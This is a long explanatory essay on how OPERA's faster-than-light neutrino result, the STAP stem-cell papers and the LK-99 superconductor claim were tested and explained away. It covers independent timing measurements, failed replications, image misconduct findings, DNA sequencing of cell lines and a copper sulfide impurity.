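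The test did depend on Cohen and Glashow's theory. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) points out that a theoretical argument can rule out a model, but only a failed repetition can rule out an experiment. Theorists soon looked for assumptions to drop, and *Superluminal Neutrinos from Gauge Field* (2011) counts three proposed ways around the argument by October. One was to let electrons travel as fast as neutrinos, which makes the threshold infinite. Cohen and Glashow had already ruled this out, noting that measurements show the top speed of electrons matches the speed of light to within one part in 10¹⁵. *A Resolution to Cherenkov-like Radiation of OPERA Neutrinos* (2011) instead questions whether the speed of light is a universal constant, unaffected by the surroundings.

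Supposing that the excess varied within the beam did not help much either. *Neutrino Splitting and Density-Dependent Dispersion Relations* (2011) shows that the ICARUS limit applies to each energy band separately.

Defenders of the neutrino result could most plausibly reject Cohen and Glashow's assumption that momentum is conserved in the usual way. Amelino-Camelia explains that their result holds for theories with a preferred frame, meaning one state of motion in which the laws of physics take a special form, as in the old idea of an ether. A theory can allow faster-than-light neutrinos and still treat all steadily moving observers alike, but it then has to modify the law of momentum conservation. Neutrinos in such a theory lose hardly any energy. However, these theories had trouble explaining why neutrinos exceeded the speed of light at 17 GeV but not at 10 MeV. Modifying momentum conservation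 was therefore logically possible but unattractive, and *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* concluded that nearly all the models proposed by then met Cohen and Glashow's assumptions closely enough to fail.

### ICARUS times the same neutrinos

ICARUS also measured the speed directly, using the short pulses that CERN had sent in the autumn of 2011 to check OPERA's result. It lost the first few days of data because a trigger signal was set wrong by 2 milliseconds, and it recorded only seven neutrinos, between 31 October and 4 November. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported in March that these were early by 0.3 ± 4.9 (stat.) ± 9.0 (sys.) ns. Seven events were enough to test OPERA's result because CERN's pulses were so short. A true lead of 60 ns would have been nearly six standard errors from the ICARUS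 measurement.

ICARUS and OPERA used the same proton monitor at CERN, the same pair of precise GPS receivers and caesium clocks, and the same timing signal from the surface laboratory at Gran Sasso. ICARUS also used OPERA's survey to calculate its distance from CERN, subtracting 55.7 metres because it was closer. But it had its own optical fibre from the surface, which the physicists calibrated in December 2011, and its own light sensors and electronics.

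A 60 ns error in the equipment that ICARUS shared with OPERA would have made the ICARUS neutrinos early too. Since they were on time, the fault was most likely in the equipment that only OPERA used, from its fibre to its detector. This would have been a valuable clue in November, but by March the bad connector was already public knowledge, and the ICARUS timing mainly confirmed that OPERA was looking in the right place.

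Two other nearby detectors had recorded the same pulses. LVD, whose muon records helped to date OPERA's fault, had 32 neutrinos, which arrived 3.1 ± 5.3 ± 8 ns late. Borexino, a detector built to study neutrinos from the Sun, had 36 usable ones, also consistent with light speed. In all, three detectors near OPERA had collected 75 events that contradicted the anomaly, which OPERA's own 20 events had seemed to confirm. Their physicists could not report this at once because none of the three detectors had been designed for such precise timing and the equipment first had to be calibrated.

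### The four measurements of May 2012

CERN then provided a better beam from 10 to 24 May 2012, with pulses 100 ns apart and six times the intensity of the autumn run. All four experiments upgraded their timing for it. In the table, a positive number means that neutrinos arrived earlier than light would have. The first error is statistical and the second is systematic. Borexino and LVD published their results with the opposite sign.

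| Detector | Neutrinos | Lead over light (ns) | Timing at Gran Sasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borexino | 62 | −0.8 ± 0.7 ± 2.9 | New GPS receiver and rubidium clock |
| ICARUS | 25 | 0.1 ± 0.7 ± 2.4 | Four routes combined, including the 2011 system and Borexino's |
| LVD | 48 | 0.3 ± 0.6 ± 3.2 | Borexino's system |
| OPERA | 104 recorded, not all usable | 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 | The 2011 system, repaired and upgraded |

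LVD and ICARUS matched each neutrino to the pulse that best fitted travel at light speed. Because the pulses were 100 ns apart, a 60 ns lead would have looked like a 40 ns delay, which is still more than ten times the measurement error.

Borexino's measurement was the most independent of OPERA's at the Italian end. *GPS-based CERN-LNGS time link for Borexino* (Caccianiga, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2012) describes its new timing system, which went into service in March. Italian and Spanish metrology institutes calibrated the link to CERN, whereas OPERA had used Swiss and German ones. The speed measurement, reported in *Measurement of CNGS muon neutrino speed with Borexino* (Alvarez Sanchez, Barzaghi and colleagues, 2012), also used a new survey of the underground halls, made jointly with LVD and ICARUS.

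LVD sent its signals to Borexino's timing system, so the two results are not independent checks of the timing. LVD did have its own detector. Its physicists rewired 58 of the detector's 840 counters and used flashes of light to test their response times.

ICARUS was the best check on the timing systems. In *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues (2012) timed the same neutrinos in four ways: with the 2011 system, with Borexino's, and with two systems that used White Rabbit, a new technology that measures the delay in a fibre continuously and so doesn't need manual recalibration. All four results agreed within their errors.

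OPERA kept most of its old equipment but replaced the light-to-voltage converter that had delayed the signal by 73 ns when a plug was poorly seated. Adam and colleagues explain that OPERA used White Rabbit to monitor the fibre delay and the clock frequency, both of which had gone wrong before. It also timed neutrinos with particle counters in its magnets, whose electronics were almost independent of the main system.

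All four experiments still depended on CERN's beam, proton monitor and timing equipment, and nobody remeasured the position of the target. For example, LVD received a new value for the delays at CERN shortly before publication, which changed its result from 0.9 ns late to 0.3 ns early. Averaging the four results would not remove a shared error like this. But a fault at CERN could have hidden a real 60 ns lead only if it shifted the results by almost exactly 60 ns in the opposite direction, which is very unlikely.

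MINOS later measured neutrino speed independently of CERN, using an American beam and a detector at each end of the route. *Precision measurement of the speed of propagation of neutrinos* (2015), based on data from March and April 2012, reported no sign of faster-than-light travel.

### Two hundred papers and few believers

Few physicists believed OPERA's result, but it inspired more than 200 preprints in six months, by Amelino-Camelia's count. He says that in his own field, quantum gravity, a result that prompted 200 studies in four or five years would count as taking the community by storm. The preprints include criticism such as Cohen and Glashow's, so only some of them tried to explain the result. He speaks of "tens" of models.

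Theoretical explanations came quickly. *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) lists one submitted on 26 September, three days after the announcement. Some theorists proposed that the neutrinos briefly turned into "sterile" neutrinos, a hypothetical type that interacts only through gravity and might take shortcuts through extra dimensions. For this to work, neutrinos would have had to change type so readily that other experiments would have detected it. Others tried to preserve relativity by arguing that, in quantum mechanics, the peak of a particle's wave can appear to travel faster than light without carrying a signal. Explaining OPERA's anomaly this way would have required the peak to shift by about 100,000 times its own width.

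Amelino-Camelia put the odds against OPERA's result at roughly ten thousand to one. In his experience, about one shocking result in a thousand survives, and this one was even less likely to because it conflicted with known physics. Many theorists worked on it anyway because they preferred a tiny chance of contributing to a great discovery to the certainty of doing sound but minor work. The number of papers about a claim is therefore a measure of how interesting it is, but poor evidence of how many people accept it. OPERA still attracted followers, and dozens of theorists spent months on models of an effect that did not exist.

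Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, studied how such surges end by tracking preprints that cited OPERA's paper and those that cited eight other surprising results in particle physics. Interest usually fades gradually. In the model that forecast best, the number of new papers per day is inversely proportional to the time since the announcement (half as many on day 100 as on day 50), so the total keeps growing slowly. OPERA's papers followed this pattern for about 190 days, then declined faster than the model predicts. Backović calls OPERA perhaps the best example of a clear cut-off and attributes it to the discovery of the experimental error.

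His 190 days ended around 30 March 2012, five weeks after news of the bad connector and two weeks after the ICARUS timing result. Cohen and Glashow had published their objection about a week after the announcement, and within a month of the announcement ICARUS had reported that the pairs they predicted were missing. Papers kept appearing anyway, and some theorists treated the objection as one more problem to solve.

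## How readers, laboratories and gene sequencing undid the STAP papers

Physicists could test OPERA's claim against a well-established theory and with three neighbouring detectors. Biologists had no theory that could rule out turning a blood cell into a stem cell with acid, so they had to examine the STAP papers, the procedure and the cells. DNA comparisons finally explained the result by showing that the supposed STAP cell lines were ordinary embryonic stem cells.

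### The evidence for STAP cells

Almost every cell in a mouse carries the same genes, but a mature cell keeps many of them switched off. Pluripotent cells have a characteristic set switched on, including *Oct4*. Embryonic stem (ES) cells, the pluripotent cells that biologists grow from early embryos, keep dividing in a dish as long as they are fed. Laboratories that work on pluripotency usually have some in their incubators.

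Obokata, Wakayama and colleagues described a new source of pluripotent cells in *Stimulus-triggered fate conversion of somatic cells into pluripotency* (2014). They took white blood cells from the spleens of week-old mice and kept them at body temperature for 25 minutes in a solution of pH 5.7, about as acidic as clean rain. They then grew the cells in a nutrient medium for a week. Most of the cells died, but between a quarter and two-thirds of the survivors glowed green.

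The glow was meant to show that *Oct4* had turned on. The mice carried an extra gene for green fluorescent protein (GFP), controlled by the same DNA switch as *Oct4*, so the two genes should turn on together. The team reported green cells in all 30 experiments with newborn spleen cells, and no green cells without the acid.

The team also made chimeras, animals that grow from a mixture of two sets of cells. They injected STAP cells into early mouse embryos and implanted the embryos in foster mothers. Ordinary blood cells contribute nothing to an embryo, whereas pluripotent cells develop into every tissue. The donor cells came from mice that make GFP throughout the body, so the cells' descendants were easy to spot. According to Niwa's *Investigation of the cellular reprogramming phenomenon* (2016), the paper's data amount to 64 chimeric mice from 264 injected embryos, or 24%. Some chimeras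 passed the donor cells' genes on to their offspring. In the most demanding version of the test, the team used embryos with doubled chromosomes, which cannot form a body of their own, and reported embryos that consisted entirely of STAP cells.

Although dying cells can glow, they can't develop into a mouse, so if the chimeras were genuine, somebody had injected pluripotent cells. The chimeras did not prove where those cells had come from, because ES cells pass the same tests.

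Obokata and colleagues therefore needed a mark that only a mature cell could carry, and T cells have one. As a T cell matures, it cuts segments out of the gene for its receptor and joins up the rest. This change is permanent and passes to all the cell's descendants. ES cells still have the uncut gene, so a pluripotent cell with a cut one must once have been a T cell. To look for the mark, researchers copy that stretch of DNA and pull the copies through a gel, in which shorter pieces travel further. Uncut DNA leaves a single band, while DNA from a population of T cells leaves a ladder of bands made by shorter pieces. Obokata and colleagues showed such a ladder from two batches of green cells and concluded that at least some of them had been T cells.

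This proof had a gap. The green cells hardly divided, so the team used them to start permanent lines, called STAP stem cells. In a follow-up protocol, the authors disclosed that none of the eight stem cell clones they had examined had the cut receptor gene. In *追記* ("Postscript"), a comment on a Japanese discussion site, kaho quotes the passage and complains that the protocol contradicts the paper in many places.

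The authors suggested that T cells might be worse than other blood cells at completing the conversion. That was possible, and only some of the treated cells were T cells. If one converted cell in ten had been a T cell, all eight clones would lack the mark 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If half had been T cells, this would happen only 0.4% of the time. Without the mark, the receptor gene offered no evidence that the permanent lines had ever been mature cells, although its absence did not refute STAP.

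### Faults that readers found in the images

RIKEN's compliance office learned of readers' concerns on 13 February 2014, 15 days after the announcement, according to RIKEN's *Interim report on the investigation of the Obokata et al. articles* (2014). It opened a preliminary inquiry the same day. On 18 February RIKEN appointed a committee under Shunsuke Ishii, one of its own senior geneticists, to investigate four of the authors: Obokata, Yoshiki Sasai, Hitoshi Niwa and Teruhiko Wakayama. The committee examined six items, cleared two in March and ruled on the other four on 1 April.

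| What looked wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unnatural look of coloured cell parts in two pictures | Not misconduct |
| Two very similar pictures of mouse placenta | Not misconduct; a picture left in by oversight |
| A lane spliced into a DNA gel | Misconduct |
| Pictures of tissue that closely resembled pictures in Obokata's doctoral thesis | Misconduct |
| A methods passage apparently copied from another paper | Not misconduct |
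| A description that differed from the procedure actually followed | Not misconduct |

The spliced lane in the gel with the T-cell evidence was the control, which showed ordinary lymphocytes for comparison with the two lanes of green cells. A control helps only if it ran alongside the samples. *RIKEN Report Is Virtual Acid Bath of Criticism for Obokata*, a post on the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler's blog, quotes the investigators' finding that Obokata had combined images of two gels from different experiments. Readers therefore could not judge from the picture whether the bands from the green cells matched those from real T cells.

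The thesis pictures concerned another standard test, in which researchers graft cells into a mouse. Pluripotent cells grow into teratomas, benign tumours containing a mix of tissues such as skin, muscle and gut. The paper reported teratomas from 8 of 20 grafts. Progress Educational Trust's *Investigation finds misconduct in acid bath stem cell research* identifies a tumour image as the one Obokata had reused. Because the image came from earlier work, it was not evidence of what the acid treatment does.

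The committee held Obokata responsible for both counts. She said she was "filled with shock and indignation" and stood by the discovery. She appealed on 8 April, and a month later RIKEN declined to reopen the case, as its *Results of deliberation on STAP cell research paper appeal* (2014) records.

The Japan Times' *Hasty Riken STAP report draws fire* (2014) complained that Riken's report, which came little more than two weeks after the interim one, had not settled whether STAP cells existed. The complaint seems only partly fair, because nobody could have settled that by inspecting pictures. Laboratory records might have helped, but the investigators found Obokata's notes so poor that others would struggle to trace her experiments.

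RIKEN's *Report on STAP Cell Research Paper Investigation* (2014) states that verification "can only be done through scientific inquiry by third parties", yet it announces an internal group to do it, led by Shinichi Aizawa, a special adviser to RIKEN. Niwa, a co-author of the papers, did part of the group's work.

The committee did not call for retraction, according to The Scientist's *Misconduct Found in STAP Case*, but RIKEN later advised it. Wakayama had argued for retraction since March, and Obokata consented on 4 June. The retraction notice of 2 July listed five errors that the investigators had not considered. Scientific American reported that four of them were captions that did not match their pictures. The fifth was more serious, because the purported STAP cells had a different genetic background from the mice that had supposedly supplied them. The authors called these discrepancies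 "inexplicable".

RIKEN (2014) announced on 5 August that Sasai, who had supervised Obokata and co-authored both papers, had died. The investigators had not found him guilty of misconduct.

### Green cells without stem cells

Other biologists tested the phenomenon itself by trying the acid bath. The published recipe looked easy, requiring newborn mice of a suitable strain, dilute acid and about a week. Knoepfler kept a public tally of attempts on his blog. Almost a dozen biologists had failed by the beginning of April, according to International Business Times' *Breakthrough Acid Stem Cell Study Author Haruko Obokata 'Guilty of Misconduct'*, while The Scientist mentioned one reported success.

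Kenneth Lee's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published a careful replication attempt on 8 May, *Transient acid treatment cannot induce neonatal somatic cells to become pluripotent* (Tang, Lo and colleagues, 2014). The group followed the STAP authors' updated protocol. They first checked that their mice could produce the green signal by looking at sperm-forming cells in the testes, which have *Oct4* switched on, and these cells did glow. Because the right acidity was a key point in the protocol, they measured the pH before and after treatment, and started at 5.6 to allow for a rise of 0.1 during the experiment.

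The treated spleen cells showed no GFP over the following week. Tang and colleagues also measured gene activity directly and found no sign that the acid had switched on *Oct4* or two other pluripotency genes. Lung cells gave the same result. The team did occasionally see green clusters, but the green cells took up propidium iodide, a dye that enters only cells with damaged membranes, so they were dead or dying.

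The glow was autofluorescence, the light that many of a cell's own molecules give off under a laser or a strong lamp. It tends to be stronger in dying cells, and an acid bath produces many of them. GFP shines mostly green, whereas autofluorescence usually covers a wide range of colours, so the two can look the same through a green filter. A red filter helps to separate them, because autofluorescent cells also give off red light, which GFP barely emits.

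Obokata's own repeat of the experiment shows how convincing this artefact could be. RIKEN let her try again under supervision from 14 July to 30 November 2014, and the head of the team published the outcome in *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* (Aizawa, 2016). Acid-treated spleen cells produced on average 10 to 16 green clumps per million cells, about a tenth of the original yield, while untreated cells produced none in 18 experiments. A laboratory that repeated only this step could therefore honestly have reported success. But most of the clumps also glowed red, and green clumps without significant red were rare.

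The marker had a second weakness. Niwa found that liver cells turned on the added GFP gene after a week in culture whether or not he had treated them, so even genuine GFP was poor evidence that a cell had become pluripotent.

### Why failures were not enough

Laboratories that reported negative results were repeatedly told that they had missed a step. This reply had some basis. The original paper and the follow-up protocol described using hydrochloric acid, but Aizawa writes that Obokata and her colleagues had mostly used ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells and makes a solution acidic. The published reports did not mention ATP, though the team's US patent application (number 14/397,080) did. Anyone who had followed the published protocol faithfully, as Tang and colleagues had, was therefore testing a method that Obokata's team seldom used.

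Among the smaller differences, Tang and colleagues had bought their mice from a different supplier. They considered whether the GFP gene in the original strain was easier to turn on, but noted that a stem cell needs its natural *Oct4* gene to be active, and they had found no activity in that gene.

Niwa's cells rarely formed clumps when treated with hydrochloric acid, and untreated cells occasionally formed them too. On the authors' advice, he switched to ATP and tried adding a growth factor, and liver cells then formed clumps reliably. About a fifth of these clumps contained one or two cells with *Oct4* protein at the level found in early embryos, or 6 to 12 cells from every 500,000 (0.0012–0.0024%). The original paper's figures for survival and green cells imply at least 5%, some 2,000 times as many. Niwa could not tell whether the treatment had created these few cells or whether they had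 been in the liver from the start.

The decisive test was whether the cells could join an embryo. The table compares the original paper with RIKEN's two attempts. The last row multiplies the number of embryos each group injected by the original success rate of 24%.

| | Original paper | Niwa | Obokata under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the cells | Spleen | Liver | Spleen |
| Embryos injected | 264 | 244 | 1,051 |
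| Embryos recovered and examined | – | 117 | 591 |
| Chimeras | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimeras expected at the original rate | – | 59 | 255 |

If something never happens in *n* tries, its true rate is very probably below 3/*n*. For Obokata's supervised attempt, that limit is 0.5%, while the paper reported 24%. Niwa also tried to grow permanent cell lines from 492 clumps in the medium for ES-like cells and 391 in the medium for placenta-like cells, but none produced a line. The original paper had reported outgrowth from 10–20% of single clumps in the ES-like medium.

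Niwa's result is more convincing because he co-authored the retracted papers, and Obokata's because nobody was better placed to prepare the cells. RIKEN gave her new rooms and fresh reagents, and other members of the team carried out the injections and molecular tests, so ES cells from her old laboratory were unlikely to get into the samples by accident.

Aizawa openly described how these conditions limited the work, which ran under tight deadlines and hostile press attention. Wakayama, who had made the original chimeras, gave no technical advice, and the RIKEN specialists did not copy his timing exactly. He had kept injected embryos until the next day before implanting them, but the specialists did this with only 82 of the 1,051. They had no time for teratoma tests. Most of the clumps also lacked the pluripotency markers that the paper had reported, which could mean that the original marker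 results were false or that Obokata had failed to make the same cells again. Aizawa could not rule out that the conditions differed from the best ones for STAP, and he left a definitive answer to further study.

Nature's *Japanese scientist resigns as STAP stem cell method fails* reported that RIKEN announced the failure on 19 December 2014, day 324, and posted Obokata's resignation letter with the results.

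Some scientists still maintained that a better protocol would make the method work. In response, a group from seven laboratories in several countries tried to reproduce the cells, and none of the laboratories could. Harvard Medical School, whose researchers led the group, says that they also ran experiments in the laboratory where STAP had originated. Alejandro De Los Angeles, who repeated the protocol at Harvard, saw the green glow, adjusted his filters to exclude autofluorescence and found no active *Oct4*. The group also noticed that the preparations could cause chemical reactions in mice that someone might mistake for a teratoma.

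By then there were plausible explanations for the original glow and perhaps the tumours, but not for the chimeras. Autofluorescence can't produce a healthy mouse with donor cells in all its tissues, and failed repeats could not show what Wakayama had injected in the original experiments.

### Identifying the cells from their DNA

Obokata had prepared the STAP cells, and Wakayama had used them to make the chimeras and the permanent stem-cell lines, so he relied on her to tell him which mice the cells came from. In March 2014 he tested several batches of STAP stem cells that he believed came from a mouse strain called 129. Two of them came from other mice, either the strain B6 or a cross known as F1. He called these "very sad results" in a message to Bioscience Technology, the magazine that published *Growing Concerns Over STAP Cell Sources* (2014).

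He called the data strong but preliminary and said that the papers' main conclusions did not depend on those batches. Accounts differ on whether the papers had included the wrong data. Akst wrote in *STAP Confusion Abounds* that they contained data only on lines from a cross of 129 and B6, but Wakayama said that one paper included some of the mistaken 129 data.

The genetic tests provided a different kind of evidence from a failed repeat. Acid might conceivably change which genes a cell uses, but it can't turn the DNA of one mouse strain into that of another. If the cell lines did not match the mice, they had come from somewhere else, no matter how skilled the people who later tried the acid bath were. By 3 June, the test results were strong enough to support the headline of Cyranoski (2014), *Genetic Tests Suggest STAP Stem Cells ‘Never Existed’*. The next day, Obokata agreed to retract.

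The method relies on single-letter differences in DNA. Mice of an inbred strain are almost identical to one another, but at a great many positions B6 mice have one letter and 129 mice another. A cross inherits one copy of each chromosome from each parent and so has both letters. Sequencing machines read millions of short fragments, and an analyst can count how often each letter occurs at a given position. The expected counts differ with the make-up of the sample, as in these invented examples:

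| Cells in the sample | Share of reads with the 129 letter |
|---|---|
| Pure B6 | 0% |
| Cross of B6 and 129 | 50% |
| The cross, with an extra copy of one chromosome | 33% or 67% on that chromosome, 50% elsewhere |
| Four-fifths cross, one-fifth B6 | 40% on nearly all chromosomes |

An extra chromosome shifts the balance only on that chromosome, unlike a mixture of cells, which shifts it across almost the whole genome. Extra chromosomes matter because pluripotent cells tend to acquire them during long periods in culture.

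This work could begin without sequencing new samples because the STAP authors had deposited RNA data, which they had collected to show which genes were active. *Analysis of chromosomal aberrations and recombination by allelic bias in RNA-Seq* explains that RNA is a copy of the DNA sequence and that cells usually copy both versions of a gene about equally. The deposited files therefore contain a partial record of the cells' genomes.

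Takaho Endo, who worked at another RIKEN centre, published his reanalysis of the STAP sequencing data on 21 September 2014, day 235. In *Quality control method for RNA-seq using single nucleotide polymorphism allele frequency*, he concluded that different types of cells and cells with abnormal chromosomes might have got into the data by mistake.

The second STAP paper described "FI" stem cells, a second kind of permanent line, which could form both the body and the placenta. Endo's most revealing result was that these were a mixture of ES cells, which form the body, and trophoblast stem cells, which form the placenta. Such a mixture would be expected to form both, the ability that had made STAP cells look more powerful than any known stem cell.

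Peter Park's group at Harvard reached the same conclusion separately. Park's colleague Francesco Ferrari and others also found that many supposed STAP cells differed genetically from their reported source cells, and that some were of the opposite sex. This work appeared in *Nature* in September 2015 without citing Endo. In *Corrigendum*, De Los Angeles, Ferrari and colleagues (2016) apologised for the omission and stated that their analysis had been independent.

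The wrong strain or sex shows that a line did not come from the stated mice, but researchers need a closer genetic match to identify its true source. Every ES line has some variants of its own, because it started from a particular embryo and has picked up new mutations in culture. If a STAP line and a stored ES line share many of these variants, they almost certainly have a common origin.

A team from RIKEN and the Tokyo Institute of Technology made this comparison by sequencing the whole genomes of leftover STAP materials. Its report also appeared in *Nature* in September 2015. Progress Educational Trust quotes the conclusion that all the materials came "from previously established ES cell lines". In *Closing the Case on STAP?*, Zusi (2015) wrote more cautiously that contamination "may have been in part to blame", but the sequencing team's wording leaves little room for another explanation.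 ES cells account for the chimeras, the permanent lines and the absence of the T-cell mark in all eight clones.

On the day of the retraction, *Nature* said in an editorial that "the editors and referees could not have detected the fatal faults in this work", and promised to scan more papers for manipulated images. The claim is reasonable for the thesis pictures, since a referee would have had to know the thesis. It is harder to accept for the identity of the cells. Park told Harvard Medical School that people with the right expertise could have discredited STAP "much earlier with the data they had already generated". His group needed less than a month once it had the data together, though it first had to struggle with incomplete and badly labelled public files. Expecting a referee to insist on complete files and know how to analyse them was a lot to ask in 2013, but a referee could also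 have asked a simpler question, whether the stem-cell lines carried the cut receptor gene.

### What remained open

The DNA evidence identified the surviving cell lines, but it did not rule out that stress could push a mature cell towards pluripotency, and a few scientists kept some interest in the idea. Qi Zhou, a cloning researcher in Beijing, told Scientific American that external stimulation might change a cell's state, though he doubted that a simple acid bath could make it fully pluripotent. Davor Solter, a developmental biologist in Singapore, thought some reprogramming conceivable but hard to detect. Niwa's handful of *Oct4*-positive cells could reflect such reprogramming, or a trace of cells that were already in the liver.

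On the day of the retraction, Charles Vacanti, Obokata's senior co-author in Boston, stated that no information had cast doubt on the phenomenon itself. But Wakayama had already reported that cell lines came from the wrong mice, and the retraction notice, which Vacanti had agreed to, described the same kind of mismatch. His defence was already weak, and the sequencing results later removed almost all support for it.

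Nobody has established how the ES cells got into the STAP cultures. On 26 December, day 331, RIKEN (2014) published the findings of a second investigating committee, made up of outside scientists and lawyers. This provided an official diagnosis nine months before the sequencing appeared in *Nature*. Fox (2015) reports in *Mystery Lingers Over STAP Acid Bath Stem Cells* that the committee identified the STAP stem cells as mostly ordinary ES lines but could not prove that Obokata had contaminated the cultures deliberately. DNA can show which line a cell came from, but not when the cell entered a dish or whether anyone put it there on purpose. Obokata denied having mixed in ES cells. The committee found two instances of misconduct by her, in addition to the two found in April, and she did not contest its conclusions by the deadline.

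## How public replication and a known impurity explained LK-99

Physicists and chemists explained the main evidence for LK-99 in 17 days, whereas RIKEN needed eleven months to establish what the STAP stem cells were. Anyone with a furnace and a vacuum pump could make LK-99, and dozens of laboratories tried. The sudden drop in resistance that had misled its discoverers came from an impurity, copper sulfide, in which physicists had known about the drop since at least 1951.

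### What a superconductor has to show

A superconductor has no electrical resistance, and it expels magnetic fields from its interior (the Meissner effect). A convincing claim of superconductivity needs evidence of both, because other effects can imitate either one.

Because no instrument can confirm a resistance of exactly zero, physicists look for a reading that falls to the limit of the instrument and stays there. They attach four contacts to the sample, send a current through the outer two and measure the voltage between the inner two, which keeps the resistance of the contacts out of the measurement. The voltmeter can still read zero on a material with high resistance if an inner contact is bad or the current bypasses the inner contacts.

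Magnetic evidence is just as easy to misread. Many ordinary substances, including water and graphite, weakly repel a magnet. This effect, called diamagnetism, is far weaker than the Meissner effect. Physicists compare the two by volume susceptibility, which is −1 for a perfect superconductor and about −0.00015 for bismuth, one of the strongest ordinary diamagnets. Garisto notes that a levitating superconductor is also so stable that experimenters can spin it or even hold it upside down.

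New ceramics are rarely pure, so a weak signal might come from a few superconducting grains in an otherwise ordinary sample. Specialists therefore could not dismiss LK-99 just because its evidence was patchy.

### Two preprints and a quarrel

Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim began studying the material in 1999, and its name combines their initials with that year. They later founded the Quantum Energy Research Centre, the start-up behind the claim. According to Lee, *Nature* rejected a paper they submitted in 2020. Their Korean-language article in a crystal-growth journal attracted little notice in spring 2023.

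On 22 July 2023, Young-Wan Kwon, the company's former chief technology officer, posted a preprint that listed Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and himself as authors. About two hours later, Hyun-Tak Kim, of the College of William & Mary, posted another with six authors, not including Kwon. Hyun-Tak Kim told New Scientist that Kwon's version contained "many defects" and had gone online without his permission. Lee told the Yonhap news agency that Kwon had acted without the other authors' consent, and said he had asked the preprint server to take the paper down. The dispute may explain why the evidence looked unfinished, but it has no bearing on whether LK-99 superconducts.

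The six-author preprint *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism* reports that the sample's resistivity (its resistance adjusted for size and shape) dropped abruptly as it cooled past 104.8 °C. It fell about tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres, but even the lower value is more than a thousand times copper's resistivity. The preprint treats the resistivity as zero only below about 60 °C, where the readings were noise.

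Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Semiconducting transport in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O sintered from Pb2SO5 and Cu3P* that the noise was about 0.1 microvolts in Kwon's preprint and about 0.1 millivolts, a thousand times more, in the six-author one. At the 30 milliamperes used for the six-author preprint, 0.1 millivolts corresponds to a resistance of about 0.003 ohms, which is about 100 times that of a copper bar the size of the sample (roughly 10 by 5 by 1 millimetres). The noise could therefore have hidden the resistance of a material that conducts far worse than copper.

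The magnetic evidence was uneven too. One sample repelled a magnetic field about 5,450 times as strongly as graphite, and another only about 23 times as strongly. The researchers argued that only a superconducting phase could explain such high ratios. They also published a video of a coin-shaped piece wobbling over a magnet with one edge apparently touching it, and conceded that the levitation was "not perfect".

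### Three days in a furnace

The six-author preprint gave a recipe that other laboratories could follow.

| Ingredients | Heating | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Lead oxide and lead sulfate, in equal parts | 725 °C for 24 hours, in air | Lanarkite |
| Copper and phosphorus, three atoms to one | 550 °C for 48 hours, in a sealed vacuum tube | Copper phosphide |
| Lanarkite and copper phosphide, ground together | 925 °C for 5–20 hours, in a sealed vacuum tube | LK-99 |

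A laboratory with two furnaces could make the lanarkite and copper phosphide at the same time, so the heating took 53 to 68 hours. Grinding, warming up and cooling down brought the total to three or four days. *Pb9Cu(PO4)6(OH)2* (2023), by a group from the United States and Europe, describes a change that saved nearly 24 hours.

None of the replication papers gives a cost. An attempt uses a few grams of common laboratory chemicals, so a rough guess is less than $100 for materials. Furnaces, X-ray machines and magnetometers cost far more, but laboratories that study solids already had them.

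The recipe was easy to follow, but the material it produced varied. Yuan Li, a physicist at Peking University, told Garisto that even his own group's batches differed slightly. Timokhin, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Manchester made the material from the same two intermediate products and found no sign of superconductivity, as they reported in *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*.

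### The first two attempts

Two groups reported on 31 July, nine days after the preprints. At India's National Physical Laboratory, Kumar and colleagues made a material whose X-ray pattern largely matched the published one. X-ray patterns show how a crystal's atoms are arranged, so the group had evidently made the right compound. The pattern also showed more copper sulfide than the Korean sample had. The pieces looked slightly melted and lacked the original's spongy texture. A small piece placed on a magnet did not levitate, and at 7 °C the material was weakly attracted to magnetic fields, whereas a superconductor would be repelled.

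Kumar and colleagues presented this result as provisional and promised more samples. A week later they posted their next preprint, *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions*.

At Beihang University in Beijing, Liu and colleagues measured LK-99 and the intermediate products of its synthesis. Lanarkite was an excellent insulator, copper phosphide was a metal, and LK-99 was a semiconductor. LK-99's resistivity was 19,400 ohm-centimetres at room temperature and rose steeply as the sample cooled. The group felt no repulsion when it put a pellet on a strong magnet. In the weak field that the Korean team had used, the Beihang group's powder gave no reliable diamagnetic signal, so any such signal was less than one-hundredth as strong as the one reported in Kwon's preprint.

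Resistivity was the most informative measurement. The Beijing and Seoul samples had nearly the same X-ray pattern, but the Beijing samples' resistivity was about a million times higher. If both consisted mainly of the same crystal, something else probably carried the current in the Seoul samples. Liu and colleagues called the discrepancy "confusing" and did not draw this conclusion. They suspected faulty electrical contacts, which can make a highly resistive material appear to have no resistance.

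### A calculation and a reading of zero

On the same day, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite* (2023), a computer calculation of how electrons would behave in LK-99. Electrons in a solid can have only certain ranges of energy, called bands. In a flat band, an electron has almost the same energy whatever its momentum, so it moves slowly and interacts strongly with other electrons. Such interactions sometimes lead to superconductivity. Griffin found flat bands in LK-99 when copper replaced lead at a position called Pb(1).

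Some readers took this as theoretical support for the claim. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (September 2023) describes what is apparently Griffin's calculation as "the first paper to prove the feasibility" of LK-99. The calculation did not prove that, because a flat band may favour superconductivity but does not guarantee it. Griffin herself pointed out that copper would have less energy at a different position, Pb(2), where it produces no half-filled flat band. An atom tends to settle where its energy is lowest, so the version of the crystal with the half-filled flat band was less likely to form.

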